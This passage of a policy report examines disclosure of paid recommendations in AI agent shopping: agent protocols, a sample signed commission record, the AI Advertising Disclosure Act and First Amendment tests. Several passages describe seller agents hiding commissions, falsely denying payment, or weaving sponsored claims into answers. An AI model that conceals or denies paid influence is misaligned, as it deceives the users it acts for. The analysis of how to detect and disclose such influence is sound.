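But "nobody pays us" is also an unverifiable claim, and a paid site can make it as easily as an unpaid one unless lying is costly. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places Grossman's model, in which lying is impossible, and Crawford and Sobel's, in which lying is free, at opposite ends of a continuum. Real sellers fall between the two because they can lie but risk a penalty under advertising law.

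A buyer agent could ask every reviewer whether anyone pays it. A paid reviewer would then have to disclose the payment, refuse to answer or falsely deny being paid. Refusing would look suspicious, and a false denial recorded in a log would be easier to prosecute than silence.

### When paying to advertise is a good sign

The label could also be good news about a product, not just bad news as discussed so far. LibreTexts' *Advertising as Information* traces the reasoning to a 1974 article by economist Phillip Nelson, who distinguished characteristics buyers can inspect before a purchase from those they discover only through use. Sellers can't easily mislead buyers about the first kind. For the second kind, an expensive advertisement may be informative even if it contains no facts, because only the maker of a good product can expect repeat purchases to cover the ad's cost.

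Suppose a placement costs $50,000 and brings in 3,000 new customers, each worth $10 in profit on the first purchase. The maker of a bad product earns $30,000 from those customers and loses $20,000 overall. If customers of a good product buy once more on average, its maker earns $60,000 and gains $10,000 overall. Only good products are then worth advertising, and buyers who understood this would prefer sponsored products. Milgrom and Roberts developed this idea into a formal model in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality* (1984). In their model, a firm can use both its introductory price and its advertising spending as signals, and repeat purchases play a crucial role.

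If agent markets worked this way, sellers would want the label, since buyers can't draw conclusions from spending they don't know about. The agents that Allouah and colleagues tested responded the opposite way, though the tags they saw were assigned at random.

The theory fits frequent purchases better than rare ones. People buy coffee every month but an air fryer only every few years, so the maker of a bad fryer may never lose a repeat sale. Advertising would be a more reliable signal if agents remembered bad purchases or pooled complaints from many users, and a less reliable one if they started each shopping session with no memory.

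How the maker pays also affects what a buyer agent can learn from a label. The $50,000 in the example is informative because the maker risks it before knowing whether customers will return. An affiliate commission is due only after a sale, so the maker of a bad fryer can offer one at no risk. A buyer agent that sees such a commission disclosed learns about the reviewer's bias but almost nothing about the fryer.

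### Marketplaces that sell the placements

The marketplace controls the sponsored tag, so a merchant can't remove it, but the marketplace has its own reason to want agents to ignore the tag, since merchants would pay more for an unlabelled placement. Assuming the same 100,000 sessions and $10 margin, a merchant facing GPT-4.1 on the web page would pay at most about $98,000 for a labelled move to the top row and $140,000 for an unlabelled one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures are about $7,500 and $35,000. In the data list, a merchant facing GPT-4.1 would pay nothing for a labelled top position.

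Marketplaces have a lot of this income to protect. *AI shopping agents threaten Amazon and Walmart's lucrative advertising businesses* (Sunil, 2026) cites a Reuters report that brands will spend an estimated $74.4 billion on advertising with US retailers, 88% of it with Amazon and Walmart. Those two companies would earn about $65 billion, mainly because people look at their pages.

AI shopping is still too small to have done much damage. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) projects that AI-driven purchases will grow from about 3% of US online sales this year to 15% in 2030. Amazon's advertising revenue grew 11% in the third quarter of 2026, its slowest rate in nearly four years, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, says outside agents have had no meaningful impact. Many people also use AI to research a product and then buy it themselves. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers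 Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's website, where people can still see ads.

A marketplace can protect its advertising income by keeping outside agents away. Amazon banned Meta's Muse in September, saying it appeared to have entered the store without authorisation and stored customers' credentials. Those complaints are serious, but the ban also keeps shoppers on pages with advertising. PYMNTS reports that Amazon is building its own agents while it blocks others. A marketplace that runs the buyer agent can decide whether that agent sees the sponsored tags.

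MediaPost's *Walmart Defines Agent Shopping In Move Toward AI-Driven Retail* (2026) describes Walmart's gateway and terms of service for shopping agents. It reports that customers must approve each purchase by default, but can authorise an agent to spend up to a set budget. When someone picks a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket. Walmart can then recommend other products itself, even if the outside agent would have ignored a sponsored listing.

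A marketplace could also sell merchants promotion that carries no sponsored tag. Allouah and colleagues suggest that paid positions may lose their value as agents take over shopping, and that marketplaces could earn more by optimising merchants' titles and images for them. If a marketplace charged for that service, a buyer agent would see the improved listing but no sign that the merchant had paid for it. The marketplace would have an even stronger incentive to sell the "Overall Pick" badge, which raised a product's chances of being chosen far more than the sponsored tag lowered them. Selling the badge while presenting it as the marketplace's own judgement would resemble the paid headphone rankings that the FTC considers deceptive.

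Large marketplaces are probably less likely than small review sites to drop their labels outright, because regulators already watch them and can fine them more. They also have a commercial reason to help catch hidden advertising on other sites. When a fryer maker secretly pays a review site's agent, the marketplace may make the sale but doesn't get the advertising money.

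## Can agent commerce protocols carry a disclosure?

A seller agent could send a sponsorship disclosure through any of the main protocols that AI agents use to talk to each other. But the five general ones, as first published, had no standard field for paid placement or the speaker's financial interest, so a buyer agent has no agreed place to look for a disclosure. The Ad Context Protocol, which advertising companies designed, has detailed rules about disclosures in ordinary advertisements, but it's unclear what it requires when an assistant talks to a brand's agent. A disclosure can also be lost between the buyer agent and the user.

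### Five general protocols

A protocol is an agreed set of message formats that lets programs from different companies work together. The table describes the launch version of the Universal Commerce Protocol and the 2025 versions of the others. Their designers have kept revising these protocols.

| Protocol | What it carries | Where a disclosure could go | Origin and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Descriptions of tools, requests to use them, and results | In a result's text, data or metadata | Anthropic released it in 2024 and gave it to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025 |
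| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Agents' profiles and the messages between them | In a message, its metadata or an extension | Google released it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | Product feeds, checkouts and payment tokens | In a product's description | OpenAI and Stripe published it in September 2025 |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Product details, checkouts and orders | In an extension | Google and Shopify launched it in January 2026 |
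| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Signed proof of what a user authorised | In an added field | Google announced it in September 2025 |

MCP lets a model use outside tools. If the review site offered a tool for finding air fryers, the buyer agent would read the tool's description, send a request and get back text or structured data. The site could mention its commission in either format. It could also mark that part of the reply as meant for the user, but MCP doesn't require the buyer agent's developer to display it.

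Under A2A, each agent publishes a card with its name, its skills and, optionally, the organisation that provides it. The card of a brand's own agent would reveal most of what a buyer agent needs to know about its interests. The card of the review site's agent would identify the site but not the appliance maker that pays it.

A2A also allows extensions, which are extra fields and rules that agents can agree to use. Developers could write one for disclosure, and a buyer agent could then refuse recommendations from any commercial agent that didn't support it. If only one buyer agent did this, it would mostly lose useful sources, so the tactic would work only if several popular buyer agents adopted it.

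ACP and UCP mainly cover products and purchases. A merchant uses ACP to send its catalogue to an assistant, which then decides which products to show and in what order. The merchant doesn't know how its products will rank when it sends the catalogue, so it can't use a "sponsored" field there to disclose a paid ranking. Whoever sells the ranking has to add the label afterwards.

The agent has already chosen what to buy by the time it opens a checkout. The launch tests in OpenAI's commerce documentation cover matters such as shipping options, taxes and payment tokens. UCP was one of several shopping announcements from AI platforms in early 2026, according to Seer Interactive's *What Marketers Should Know About the Ecommerce Advertising Landscape Q1 2026* (2026).

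In March 2026, OpenAI reportedly withdrew Instant Checkout, the ChatGPT feature it had created ACP for. Its newer Wallet feature again completes purchases inside ChatGPT, so the question of what an approval screen should disclose is still relevant.

### Four calls to a brand's agent

The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) lets AI agents find, buy and manage advertising space, using MCP and A2A to carry its messages. Its Sponsored Intelligence part, introduced in the test versions of AdCP 3.0, covers conversations between an AI assistant and a brand's agent. Scope3's *AI-Native Advertising Surfaces*, a marketing article from a company that helped launch AdCP, describes the business model as brands paying to put their influence in the same "reasoning context" as the assistant's response.

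Suppose a fryer brand has paid for such a conversation. The company that runs the assistant, which AdCP calls the host, makes four calls to the brand's agent. AdCP (2026) lists their fields:

1. `si_get_offering` asks about a particular offer. The host must give the offer's ID and can add what the user wants, such as an air fryer under $120. The brand's agent must reply whether the offer is available, and can include matching products and a token that identifies the offer later.
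2. `si_initiate_session` opens the conversation. The host must send the user's intent and an identity record. It can also send the ID of an advertising purchase, the placement and the offer's token. The brand's agent returns a session ID.
3. `si_send_message` carries each turn of the conversation. The reply can include the brand's answer and a suggestion to move on to a purchase.
4. `si_terminate_session` ends the conversation for one of five reasons: the user left, the session timed out, the host stopped it, the conversation finished naturally, or the user is ready to buy.

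If the user is ready to buy, the brand's agent returns a checkout address, a token and an expiry time for use with ACP. SkillsMP's *build-si-agent*, a guide for developers, explains that the host keeps control of the user relationship, consent and checkout. The brand's agent controls its own voice, product knowledge and record of the conversation.

AdCP names no field in these calls for a payer or a sponsorship disclosure. The closest is the ID of the advertising purchase, which presumably links the conversation to the campaign that paid for it. But the ID is optional, and the host sends it to the brand's agent, which needs no disclosure that the brand is advertising. The ID doesn't help the user, but it might help an investigator connect a transcript to a payment.

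Several fields, such as the one for the brand's response, can hold further data, so a disclosure could go inside them. The developer guide gives one example of this data, a product card that the assistant can show to the user, which must have a title and a price. According to the guide, an agent will fail validation if it calls the price "display_price", but the guide doesn't mention any failure for leaving out who paid.

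### What AdCP 3.0 requires

AdCP 3.0's clearest disclosure rules are for ordinary advertisements. AdCP's *Release Notes* describe how an advertiser can list required disclosures in its brief. For each one, the advertiser can specify the wording, the position, the minimum duration, the places where it applies and whether it must stay visible throughout. An advertising format has to declare which positions it supports. The protocol has an error code for when a format can't show a required disclosure as specified, and the advertiser's agent can then choose another format.

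These rules cover an advertisement's path from the advertiser, through whoever makes and displays it, to the people who see it. They carry whatever text the advertiser puts in the brief, which could include "Paid for by" and a name. AdCP 3.0 also has fields for disclosing that AI made an advertisement, but those fields don't disclose who paid for it.

Accounts of Sponsored Intelligence are much less specific. The release notes' summary of the first test version covers managing sessions, agreeing on capabilities and handing over to a checkout, but not disclosure. Scope3 lists "disclosure requirements" among the things that version 3.0 covers, but doesn't explain them. *Sponsored intelligence (SI)*, a glossary entry by the advertising vendor Thrad, also refers to disclosure rules in the protocol. It adds that payment may influence which suitable options the assistant brings up, but never what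 the assistant states as fact. None of these accounts establishes who must disclose what to whom.

The limit Thrad describes would allow a lot of hidden influence, since a payment could still determine which of five suitable fryers the user hears about.

The host would be the best party to disclose the payment to the user. It or its advertising partner sold the placement, so it knows why the assistant opened a conversation with that brand and not with a competitor, which the user may not know. But the host earns money from the arrangement, so it has a reason to keep the notice small.

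Growl's *Ad Context Protocol Explained* lists AdCP 3.1, released on 18 June 2026, as the current version. Sponsored Intelligence has experimental status in AdCP, which lets its designers change it with six weeks' notice. A disclosure field would therefore be easier to add now than after many companies had built on it.

Companies already sell similar conversations. AdExchanger's *Brands Can Now Deploy Their Own Agents Inside Publisher Chatbots* reports that Dappier lets advertisers put brand agents into AI chats on publishers' websites, and that the baby monitor company Miku was an early customer. Dappier supports AdCP for buying these campaigns and managing the brand agents, but its documentation doesn't list Sponsored Intelligence among the parts of AdCP it implements. An advertiser can apparently use AdCP to buy a sponsored conversation that runs under another system.

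### Transparency for advertisers

The advertising industry has argued about AdCP since Scope3, Yahoo, PubMatic and three other companies launched it on 15 October 2025. PPC Land's *Ad tech industry debates agentic AI protocol amid transparency concerns* reports that some observers considered it necessary infrastructure, while critics doubted that another standard would solve the basic problems of automated advertising. PPC Land's *Ad Context Protocol divides advertising industry on agentic AI standards* describes others who asked why the industry needed a new protocol when it underused the standards it had. But in ExchangeWire's collection of reactions, a contributor from the advertising technology firm Chalice expected a shared language to make decisions more transparent.

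That argument predates Sponsored Intelligence and was mostly about the trade in advertising space. Advertisers want to know which websites showed their advertisements, how many people saw them and which intermediaries took a share of the money. AdCP could meet those needs very well without helping a shopper who wants to know whether money influenced a recommendation.

Version 3.0 added many checks for advertisers. For example, an advertiser can appoint a governance agent that approves or rejects spending and signs its decisions. A seller working with such an agent has to consult it before committing the advertiser's budget. The advertiser can also retrieve an audit log. A shopper's agent has no comparable call to find out who paid for a conversation.

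AdCP's governance may help to explain this. The organisation behind AdCP has four equally weighted voting classes, for brands, agencies, publishers and technology providers, but none for consumers. A company that makes buyer agents could presumably join as a technology provider, but it might also sell placements.

IAB Tech Lab, an older advertising standards body, has been developing its own protocols for agents since November 2025. If the industry ends up with two standards, somebody will have to add a disclosure field to both or write a translation between them.

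### What a signed payment proves

AP2 deals with a problem that buyer agents create for banks and shops, which is how to know that a person really authorised a purchase. It uses signed records called mandates. When the person is present, buying the fryer works roughly like this:

1. The shop signs a cart that contains the $110 fryer, so that nobody can change the contents or the price without detection.
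2. The person reviews the cart and approves it with a cryptographic key on their own device.
3. The payment network receives a related record, which shows that an AI agent took part.

If the person won't be present, they can sign an instruction beforehand, such as "buy an air fryer under $120 by Friday", and the agent has to stay within it.

These signatures are good evidence that the person approved a particular purchase or set particular limits, but not of why the agent chose this fryer. Suppose two people buy the same $110 fryer from the same shop. One agent relied on an independent laboratory test, and the other on the review site that hid its commission. The two sets of mandates would be identical apart from names, times and reference numbers, so nobody could tell from them which agent had followed a paid recommendation. An advance instruction to buy a fryer for less than $120 wouldn't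 help either, because both purchases satisfy it.

ACP's payment tokens don't help with this either. Each token has an allowance that limits how the merchant can use it. The allowance protects the person from a $310 charge, but not from a biased choice that costs $110.

AP2's designers could add a disclosure to the data that the person signs. The signature would then prove that the approved record included a notice about the commission, although the person might not have read it. An investigator would still need the conversation to find out what persuaded the agent.

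Signed activity logs could leave the same gap. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that the IETF, an internet standards body, hosts but hasn't endorsed. It has no known adoption. It proposes signed receipts for decisions about agents' use of tools, because a dishonest operator could otherwise alter or omit log entries unnoticed. The receipts include the tool's name, the decision and the time, but omit the prompts and raw requests to protect sensitive data. A receipt could help prove that a buyer agent had consulted the review site's tool at 2:14 p.m., but it wouldn't show whether the reply mentioned a commission.

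### A sample disclosure record

AdCP 3.1 includes a signature type that would suit disclosures better. When an agent asks a brand's agent to verify a claim about the brand, the signature ties the answer to that request, to the agent that answered and to a limited period, so nobody can reuse it later as the answer to something else. A seller agent could sign a statement about payment in the same way.

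For the $110 fryer, the review site's record might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Speaker | The review site's shopping agent, at its web address |
| Principal | The company that publishes the review site |
| Payer | The maker of the $110 fryer |
| Basis of payment | 10% of the price if the buyer uses the site's link; 3% on the other fryers compared |
| Scope | This recommendation of this model, in this conversation |
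| Signature | Made with the publisher's key, and covering the fields above, the recommendation itself and the time |

A buyer agent could work out from this that the site earns $11.00 if the person buys the $110 fryer and $2.67 if they buy the $89 one. That $8.33 difference is a better measure of the site's bias than the word "sponsored". The record would also disclose more than American guidance requires of reviewers.

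The disclosure record names the speaker and the principal separately because one company may run agents for many others. It also states which recommendations it covers, so that the site can't use one general notice for all of them and a buyer agent doesn't discount advice that nobody paid for. The signature covers the recommendation so that nobody can attach the record to a different one.

The record covers only the review site's commission. If a marketplace had also taken payment to rank the fryer higher in its search results, the marketplace would have to issue a separate record. The review site's agent should also state the commission in an ordinary sentence, for people and for buyer agents that can't read the record.

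### From the seller agent to the user

If everything works, the record reaches the user in four steps:

1. The review site's agent sends the record with its recommendation.
2. A research agent, which reads sources on behalf of the main buyer agent, checks the signature and passes on both the recommendation and the record.
3. The main buyer agent compares the fryers, taking the commission into account, and keeps the record with its choice.
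4. The approval screen shows the fryer, the price and a line such as "The site that recommended this earns $11 if you buy it."

The review site's agent can omit the record, and the buyer agent then can't tell whether anybody pays the site. Protocol designers could remove that ambiguity by having every commercial recommendation include a record, with "none" as a possible entry for the payer. A paid site that entered "none" would then be signing a false statement.

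The company that runs the buyer agent can also leave the disclosure off the approval screen. It may want to protect its own fee, or it may have designed the screen to fit only a picture and a price.

A signature proves that the holder of the site's key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. A site could sign a statement that it earns 3% on every fryer when the maker of the $110 model pays it 10%.

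AdCP 3.1's method for checking business relationships could help here. A brand can publish a file on its website that names its parent company, and the parent can publish a list of its brands. Other agents trust the relationship only if both sides confirm it. If fryer makers published lists of the sites they pay, a buyer agent could compare a site's record with the makers' lists. That would expose a site that hid its commission if the maker reported it honestly, but not if the two had agreed to hide it.

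The record can get lost between the review site and the research agent even if nobody is dishonest. AdCP lets developers add their own fields to a message, and agents that don't recognise such a field ignore it without reporting an error. Developers can therefore easily add a disclosure field without breaking older software, but the review site could then truthfully claim to have sent a disclosure that the receiving agent ignored.

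An intermediary could also pass on the recommendation without the record. The buyer agent could detect this if it accepted only signed recommendations, because the site's signature covers both and wouldn't match the recommendation alone. If the agent also accepted unsigned text, it couldn't tell that a record had been removed.

A disclosure is probably most easily lost in the summary. A research agent might read a dozen pages and report to the main agent that "a review site recommends the $110 model for its even cooking". That is accurate but leaves out the site's commission. AI answers already leave out nearly all affiliate disclosures in this way. If each of the three handovers between the four steps independently kept the disclosure 90% of the time, it would reach the user in about 73% of cases (0.9³).

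Some advertising products make a disclosure more likely to be lost by mixing paid and unpaid text. Affinity's *AI Search with Sponsored Text Weaving* explains how a company's language model can include sponsored mentions in an answer alongside ordinary recommendations. Affinity's *Contextual Weaving Format* is a custom format built on AdCP and is not part of the core standard. Once a model has rewritten a sponsored claim in its own words, another agent that summarises the answer may be unable to tell which part was paid for.

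By contrast, NAI's *Advertising in AI Chatbots* includes screenshots from May 2026 of ChatGPT displaying a Volkswagen advertisement below its answer, visibly separated from the answer and labeled as sponsored. A label like that is less likely to be dropped because it doesn't depend on a model repeating it.

Buyer agents could use a similar separation internally. The software around the model could store each disclosure record with the product it concerns, so the model wouldn't have to mention commissions in its summary. When the main agent chose the $110 fryer, the software would send every record for that fryer to the approval screen. The user might see a payment that hadn't influenced the choice, but disclosure wouldn't depend on the agent identifying what had influenced it.

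Two small independent proposals address parts of this problem, though neither has any known adoption. *Agent-Native Ad Disclosure Minimums (v0.1)* would require agents to classify promotional content explicitly and keep it recognisable as promotion when other agents summarise it. *MCP Ad Format Specification v1.0* would require a "Sponsored" label in the user's language. It would also make billing depend on a signed confirmation from the user's AI software that the advertisement appeared.

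An affiliate network could apply that billing rule to disclosures, paying the review site its $11 only after the buyer agent confirmed that the approval screen had shown the commission. The site would then lose the $11 whenever its disclosure didn't appear, so it would have a reason to send the record in a form that buyer agents could use. The rule would not cover payments made outside the network, and a dishonest buyer agent could confirm a notice it never displayed.

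## Should promoting agents have to disclose to other agents?

When an agent that appears independent recommends a product to another agent, it should probably have to disclose who pays it. The buyer never sees that conversation, and reading a disclosure takes software very little computation. The most serious objection is that today's buyer agents might respond to disclosures by rejecting good products. The main American proposal, the AI Advertising Disclosure Act, focuses on people who read chatbots' answers and would cover messages between agents only in some cases.

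### The case for a duty

Someone who reads the air fryer review page can look for an affiliate notice, or see that every link leads to the same shop. If a buyer agent consults the review site's agent instead, the person typically sees only a product and a price. They have no reason to suspect a payment, so they won't ask about it or complain to a regulator, and only the buyer agent can discount the recommendation.

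An agent can't tell a paid reviewer from an honest one by reasoning carefully about the recommendation, because both can recommend a $110 fryer in identical words. The review site already knows what it earns, but the agent would have to look for an affiliate policy, which may not give the rates and may not exist if the site takes flat fees.

Disclosure costs very little. A sentence about a commission is about 20 tokens long, so a buyer agent's operator who pays $5 per million tokens would spend a hundredth of a cent to read it. A person who buys the $110 fryer when the better one costs $89 loses $21, which would pay for reading 210,000 such sentences. The main cost to the review site would be lost sales, and it would lose those only because the information mattered to buyers or their agents.

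Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, argue that any AI system with advertising must be able to trace its answers to their sources. In their design, an assistant fetches ordinary information and advertisements separately, and the system puts a special tag around the sponsored text before the model reads it. The system then records which pieces of text contributed to each token of the answer. The operator can use this record to attach a disclosure to the right sentence, and an auditor can check the record later.

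Wu and Bao propose this design without testing it, and it works only if somebody tags the sponsored text. An operator can tag advertisements it sold itself. But if the review site's agent sends a paid recommendation without disclosing the payment, the system will treat it as ordinary information. Its record will correctly trace the recommendation to the review site, but not to whoever paid for it. Even a very careful assistant therefore depends on the sender to disclose.

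### Pachal's hired researcher

Pachal argues against labelling commercial sources in AI answers. In Pachal's view, someone who asks an AI for air fryer recommendations is in effect hiring a researcher, whose job is to weigh everything, including sponsorship, and come back with the best answer. Pachal thinks it would be silly to make the researcher stamp every brochure and hand over the pile. In an impact.com survey that Pachal cites, 24% of shoppers who use AI said they do so to avoid sponsored results and advertising.

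Pachal also has two practical concerns. Readers might take a label to mean that the AI company received the money, when it went to a publisher. A label might also make them doubt an answer that was already the best available.

These are good reasons not to show people a label for every source. They don't count against letting the researcher know who paid for the brochures, and the analogy depends on the researcher knowing this. Pachal replies that an AI capable of solving hard mathematical problems can probably weigh the commercial intent of a brand's FAQ page. That is plausible for a brand's own page, where the interest is obvious, but less so for a review site that looks independent, because being good at mathematics doesn't let an AI see the terms of a private contract.

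The agent could guess the commission rates. If it assumed that the review site earns 5% on every fryer, it would estimate that the site earns $1.05 more from the $110 model than from the $89 one. If the actual rates are 10% and 3%, the difference is $8.33. An agent that assumed the worst about every reviewer would avoid being fooled, but it would also ignore honest advice.

Wu and Bao considered two ways to remove advertising from a finished answer, and neither would help much here. A second model could rewrite the answer without the promotional parts, but Wu and Bao doubt that it could identify them, since a commercial recommendation can look exactly like real advice. The user could also ask the same question from several accounts or locations and keep only what the answers have in common. This works only if the advertising varies between answers. If one maker pays for every recommendation,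 the $110 fryer will appear in every answer and won't be removed.

### Other objections

If nearly every shopping answer had a label, as Pachal expects, the labels might mean little to people. Disclosures between agents wouldn't have this problem, because a buyer agent could read a dozen of them and show the person one line about the fryer it chose. Even if every reviewer had to send one, the disclosures would remain informative as long as they included the rates, because an agent can compare 10% with 3%.

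The best-supported objection is that agents might reject good products. In the test by Allouah and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mostly avoided products with a "sponsored" data field, although those products were no worse than the others. A new company with an excellent fryer may have to advertise before anyone notices it, and a disclosure duty could make that advertising worthless.

Disclosing exact amounts might help, since an agent could compare an $11 commission with the price difference between two fryers. Developers also have a reason to correct an overreaction that makes their users pay more. Nobody has shown that either would work. Lawmakers could therefore require disclosure but let a regulator set the wording and revise it after testing. That would limit the damage from a poorly designed disclosure, though honest advertisers could still lose sales before it was revised.

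Ferguson would try existing law before writing new law. Existing law probably covers a paid recommendation that reaches a consumer through an agent, but a seller could argue that it misled no human, and current guidance doesn't specify where software should look for a disclosure. The FTC could address both points with new guidance, but it couldn't use guidance to create a penalty for a first violation, so deterrence is part of the case for legislation.

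Small sellers would struggle to support several protocols at once. Affiliate networks often already hold the commission rates, so they could supply a ready-made record with each link, which a one-person review site would only need to pass on. Sites that negotiate private deals would have to fill in the record themselves.

Foreign sellers are harder to regulate. Suppose domestic review sites disclose their commissions and foreign ones don't. If buyer agents penalise disclosure but not silence, the law will move sales to the foreign sites. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by also putting duties on the fryer maker and the marketplace, which usually have assets in the countries where they sell.

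### The AI Advertising Disclosure Act

In August 2026 Seth Magaziner, a Democratic congressman from Rhode Island, introduced a bill called the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Representative Magaziner's office (2026), in *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose Paid Content*, presents it as extending to AI the transparency that already applies to advertising on television, radio and social media. The operator of a chatbot or AI search feature would have to disclose when a response:

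- mentions or recommends a product under a commercial arrangement, even if the user didn't ask for a recommendation
- gives general advice that such an arrangement influenced, including by leaving out a brand
- draws on standing instructions, retrieved sources or additional training data that a third party provided or funded under such an arrangement
- contains an affiliate link or referral code

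The bill defines a "commercial arrangement" as any exchange of money, data, preferential access or other consideration that influences an AI's response. The definition doesn't require the AI company to be a party to the exchange. Read broadly, the clause on funded sources would therefore apply whenever ChatGPT relied on a fryer review funded by commissions. Most shopping answers cite at least one commercial page, so most might need a notice, as Pachal warns. The bill defines "sponsored content" more narrowly, requiring an arrangement between the operator and a third party, but it uses that term only in a ban on presenting sponsored content as the product of "organic AI reasoning".

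The disclosure would have to be in plain language, be visible without scrolling, and appear no later than the content it concerns. It would have to identify the kind of relationship, such as an affiliate partnership, but not the amount paid or the payer's name. It would also have to stay with the conversation if someone saved, exported or shared it, which could help when one agent passes a saved conversation to another.

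The bill would let users ask whether payment had influenced any response in a conversation. It would also require operators to keep an internal registry of the arrangements that influence their tools' output, which would give investigators the payment records that a transcript lacks. The bill bans instructing an AI system to deny a commercial relationship when someone asks directly, but that wouldn't clearly cover a chatbot that denied one without being instructed to.

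Three groups could enforce the law:

1. The FTC could treat a violation as a breach of one of its own rules, so it could seek civil penalties for a knowing first offence.
2. State attorneys general could sue on behalf of residents.
3. An injured person could recover their actual loss or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. Courts could triple the award if the violation was wilful or knowing.

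The $1,000 matters because the loss from a hidden commission is usually too small to justify a lawsuit. In the earlier example, a merchant gained $28,000 by hiding a label. If an operator gained that much under this bill, 28 successful claims at $1,000 each would cancel the gain.

The bill doesn't mention messages between agents. It applies to operators that deploy an AI tool "for consumer-facing use" with more than 50,000 monthly active users. Muse easily qualifies, so Meta would have to disclose a covered arrangement when Muse recommended a fryer to its user. A review site that built an agent only to answer other agents would probably be exempt, because that agent isn't consumer-facing.

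The result may be different if the site offers the same agent to human readers and has enough of them. The duty applies to "the response of a covered tool", whoever receives it, so read literally, it would require disclosure of a paid recommendation to a buyer agent. However, a court could decide that Congress meant only human readers, because a rule about scrolling makes little sense unless somebody is looking at a screen. The user threshold would also let a fryer maker pay 20 review sites with 40,000 monthly users each without any of them having to disclose anything.

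The bill could still indirectly lead to disclosure between agents. The basic duty has no exception for operators that didn't know about a payment. If the broad reading of the clause on funded sources is correct, Meta would risk claims over commissions that other companies had hidden from Muse. Meta would have good reason to accept recommendations only from agents that disclose who pays them.

According to PolicySoup, the AI Advertising Disclosure Act (H.R. 10146) is before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters will almost certainly need to reintroduce it.

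### Payments with no message to label

Even a disclosure duty that covered every message between agents would miss some payments. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, warned in letters of 22 January that an advertiser could pay a developer to train a chatbot more heavily on the advertiser's commercial content (Senator Markey's office, 2026). If a fryer maker paid a buyer agent's developer to do this, the agent might favour the maker's fryers without receiving any message from a seller. The agent couldn't report the payment unless the developer had told it.

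Markey asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they had made or planned such agreements, and whether they would commit to clearly disclosing any they made. He also asked how they would find out whether their disclosures worked. That question deserves more attention, because many people in experiments overlooked or misunderstood labels. The letters concern human users and create no legal duty, but Magaziner's bill would cover additional training data that a third party paid for.

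The same bias could arise by accident. Wu and Bao warn that models trained on conversations containing advertising may in effect lose the information that the content was sponsored. The buyer agent could then go on preferring a fryer after its maker had stopped paying. Machine-readable disclosures would help developers find the paid passages, but removing those passages doesn't fully solve the problem. Users' replies might then refer to things no longer in the conversation, which could teach a model to make things up.

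### Compelled disclosure and the First Amendment

An American disclosure duty would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. The U.S. Supreme Court set the main test for commercial disclosures in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised for clients harmed by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. His advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe other costs. The court allowed Ohio to discipline him for the omission.

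Under *Zauderer*, the government can generally require a disclosure if:

1. it consists of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms on which the speaker's services are available
2. it is reasonably related to preventing deception of consumers
3. it isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome

Under *Zauderer*, the government doesn't have to choose the least restrictive method or address every part of a problem at once. It also doesn't need a survey to prove a risk of deception that is obvious. If *Zauderer* doesn't apply, courts usually use intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial government interest without restricting speech too much.

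A disclosure such as "We earn a 10% commission if you buy this fryer" is factual and concerns the site's own business. A compulsory statement that "this advice is biased" would be much harder to defend. The connection to consumer deception is less certain when only software reads the message, though the government could reply that the agent chooses on a consumer's behalf. Justice William Brennan argued in a partial dissent that governments should have to show that an advertisement was inherently likely to deceive or produce evidence that it had deceived people. If a court took that stricter view, the lack of experiments on conversations between agents would weaken the government's case.

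A review site could also argue that the duty is unduly burdensome. The Supreme Court recognised that some disclosure requirements might discourage lawful advertising. If popular buyer agents nearly stopped choosing fryers that carried a commission, the site could cite that as evidence.

A recent ruling on algorithmic pricing supports disclosure requirements. The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025) reproduces Judge Jed Rakoff's decision on a New York law that makes shops disclose when an algorithm has set a price using a customer's personal data. Rakoff applied the *Zauderer* test and held that a disclosure isn't controversial merely because a company would rather not make it. He also rejected the argument that the test applies only to disclosures that correct deceptive statements. On appeal, the NRF (2026), a retail trade group, argues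 that the disclosure is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. According to the privacy group EPIC, the retailers object partly because some consumers may dislike the practice. Review sites could object to disclosing commissions for the same reason.

In August 2026 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to apply *Zauderer* to a New York City law that required delivery apps to share customers' details with restaurants. Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps' data unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the court objected because the apps had to disclose information about their customers, not just about their own services. A rule requiring a site to disclose its commission rates would cover the site's own information, but a rule that also made it reveal who had bought fryers through its links could fail for the same reason.

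The First Amendment can protect a seller's message even if software wrote it. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) describes a September ruling that rent recommendations generated by software are commercial speech. The judge temporarily blocked a law restricting how landlords could use the recommendations, but called the decision close. Courts would probably judge a disclosure requirement more leniently than a restriction on use.

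Marketplaces might have a further defence. Goldman argues in *Zauderer and Compelled Editorial Transparency* (2023) that *Zauderer* doesn't cover laws that make internet services reveal how they select and present other people's content. A law that required a marketplace to explain its whole ranking method would be vulnerable to this argument. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by requiring marketplaces to disclose only that a merchant had paid for a position.

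### Four designs and one air fryer

Suppose the maker of the $110 fryer pays the review site a 10% commission and buys a high position on the marketplace. Lawmakers could hold the maker, the review site or the marketplace responsible for disclosing these payments, or leave disclosure to a voluntary standard.

| Who is responsible | The review site's commission | The marketplace position | If the review site is abroad |
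|---|---|---|---|
| Fryer maker | Covered through its contract with the site | Covered if the marketplace passes it on | Still covered if the maker sells locally |
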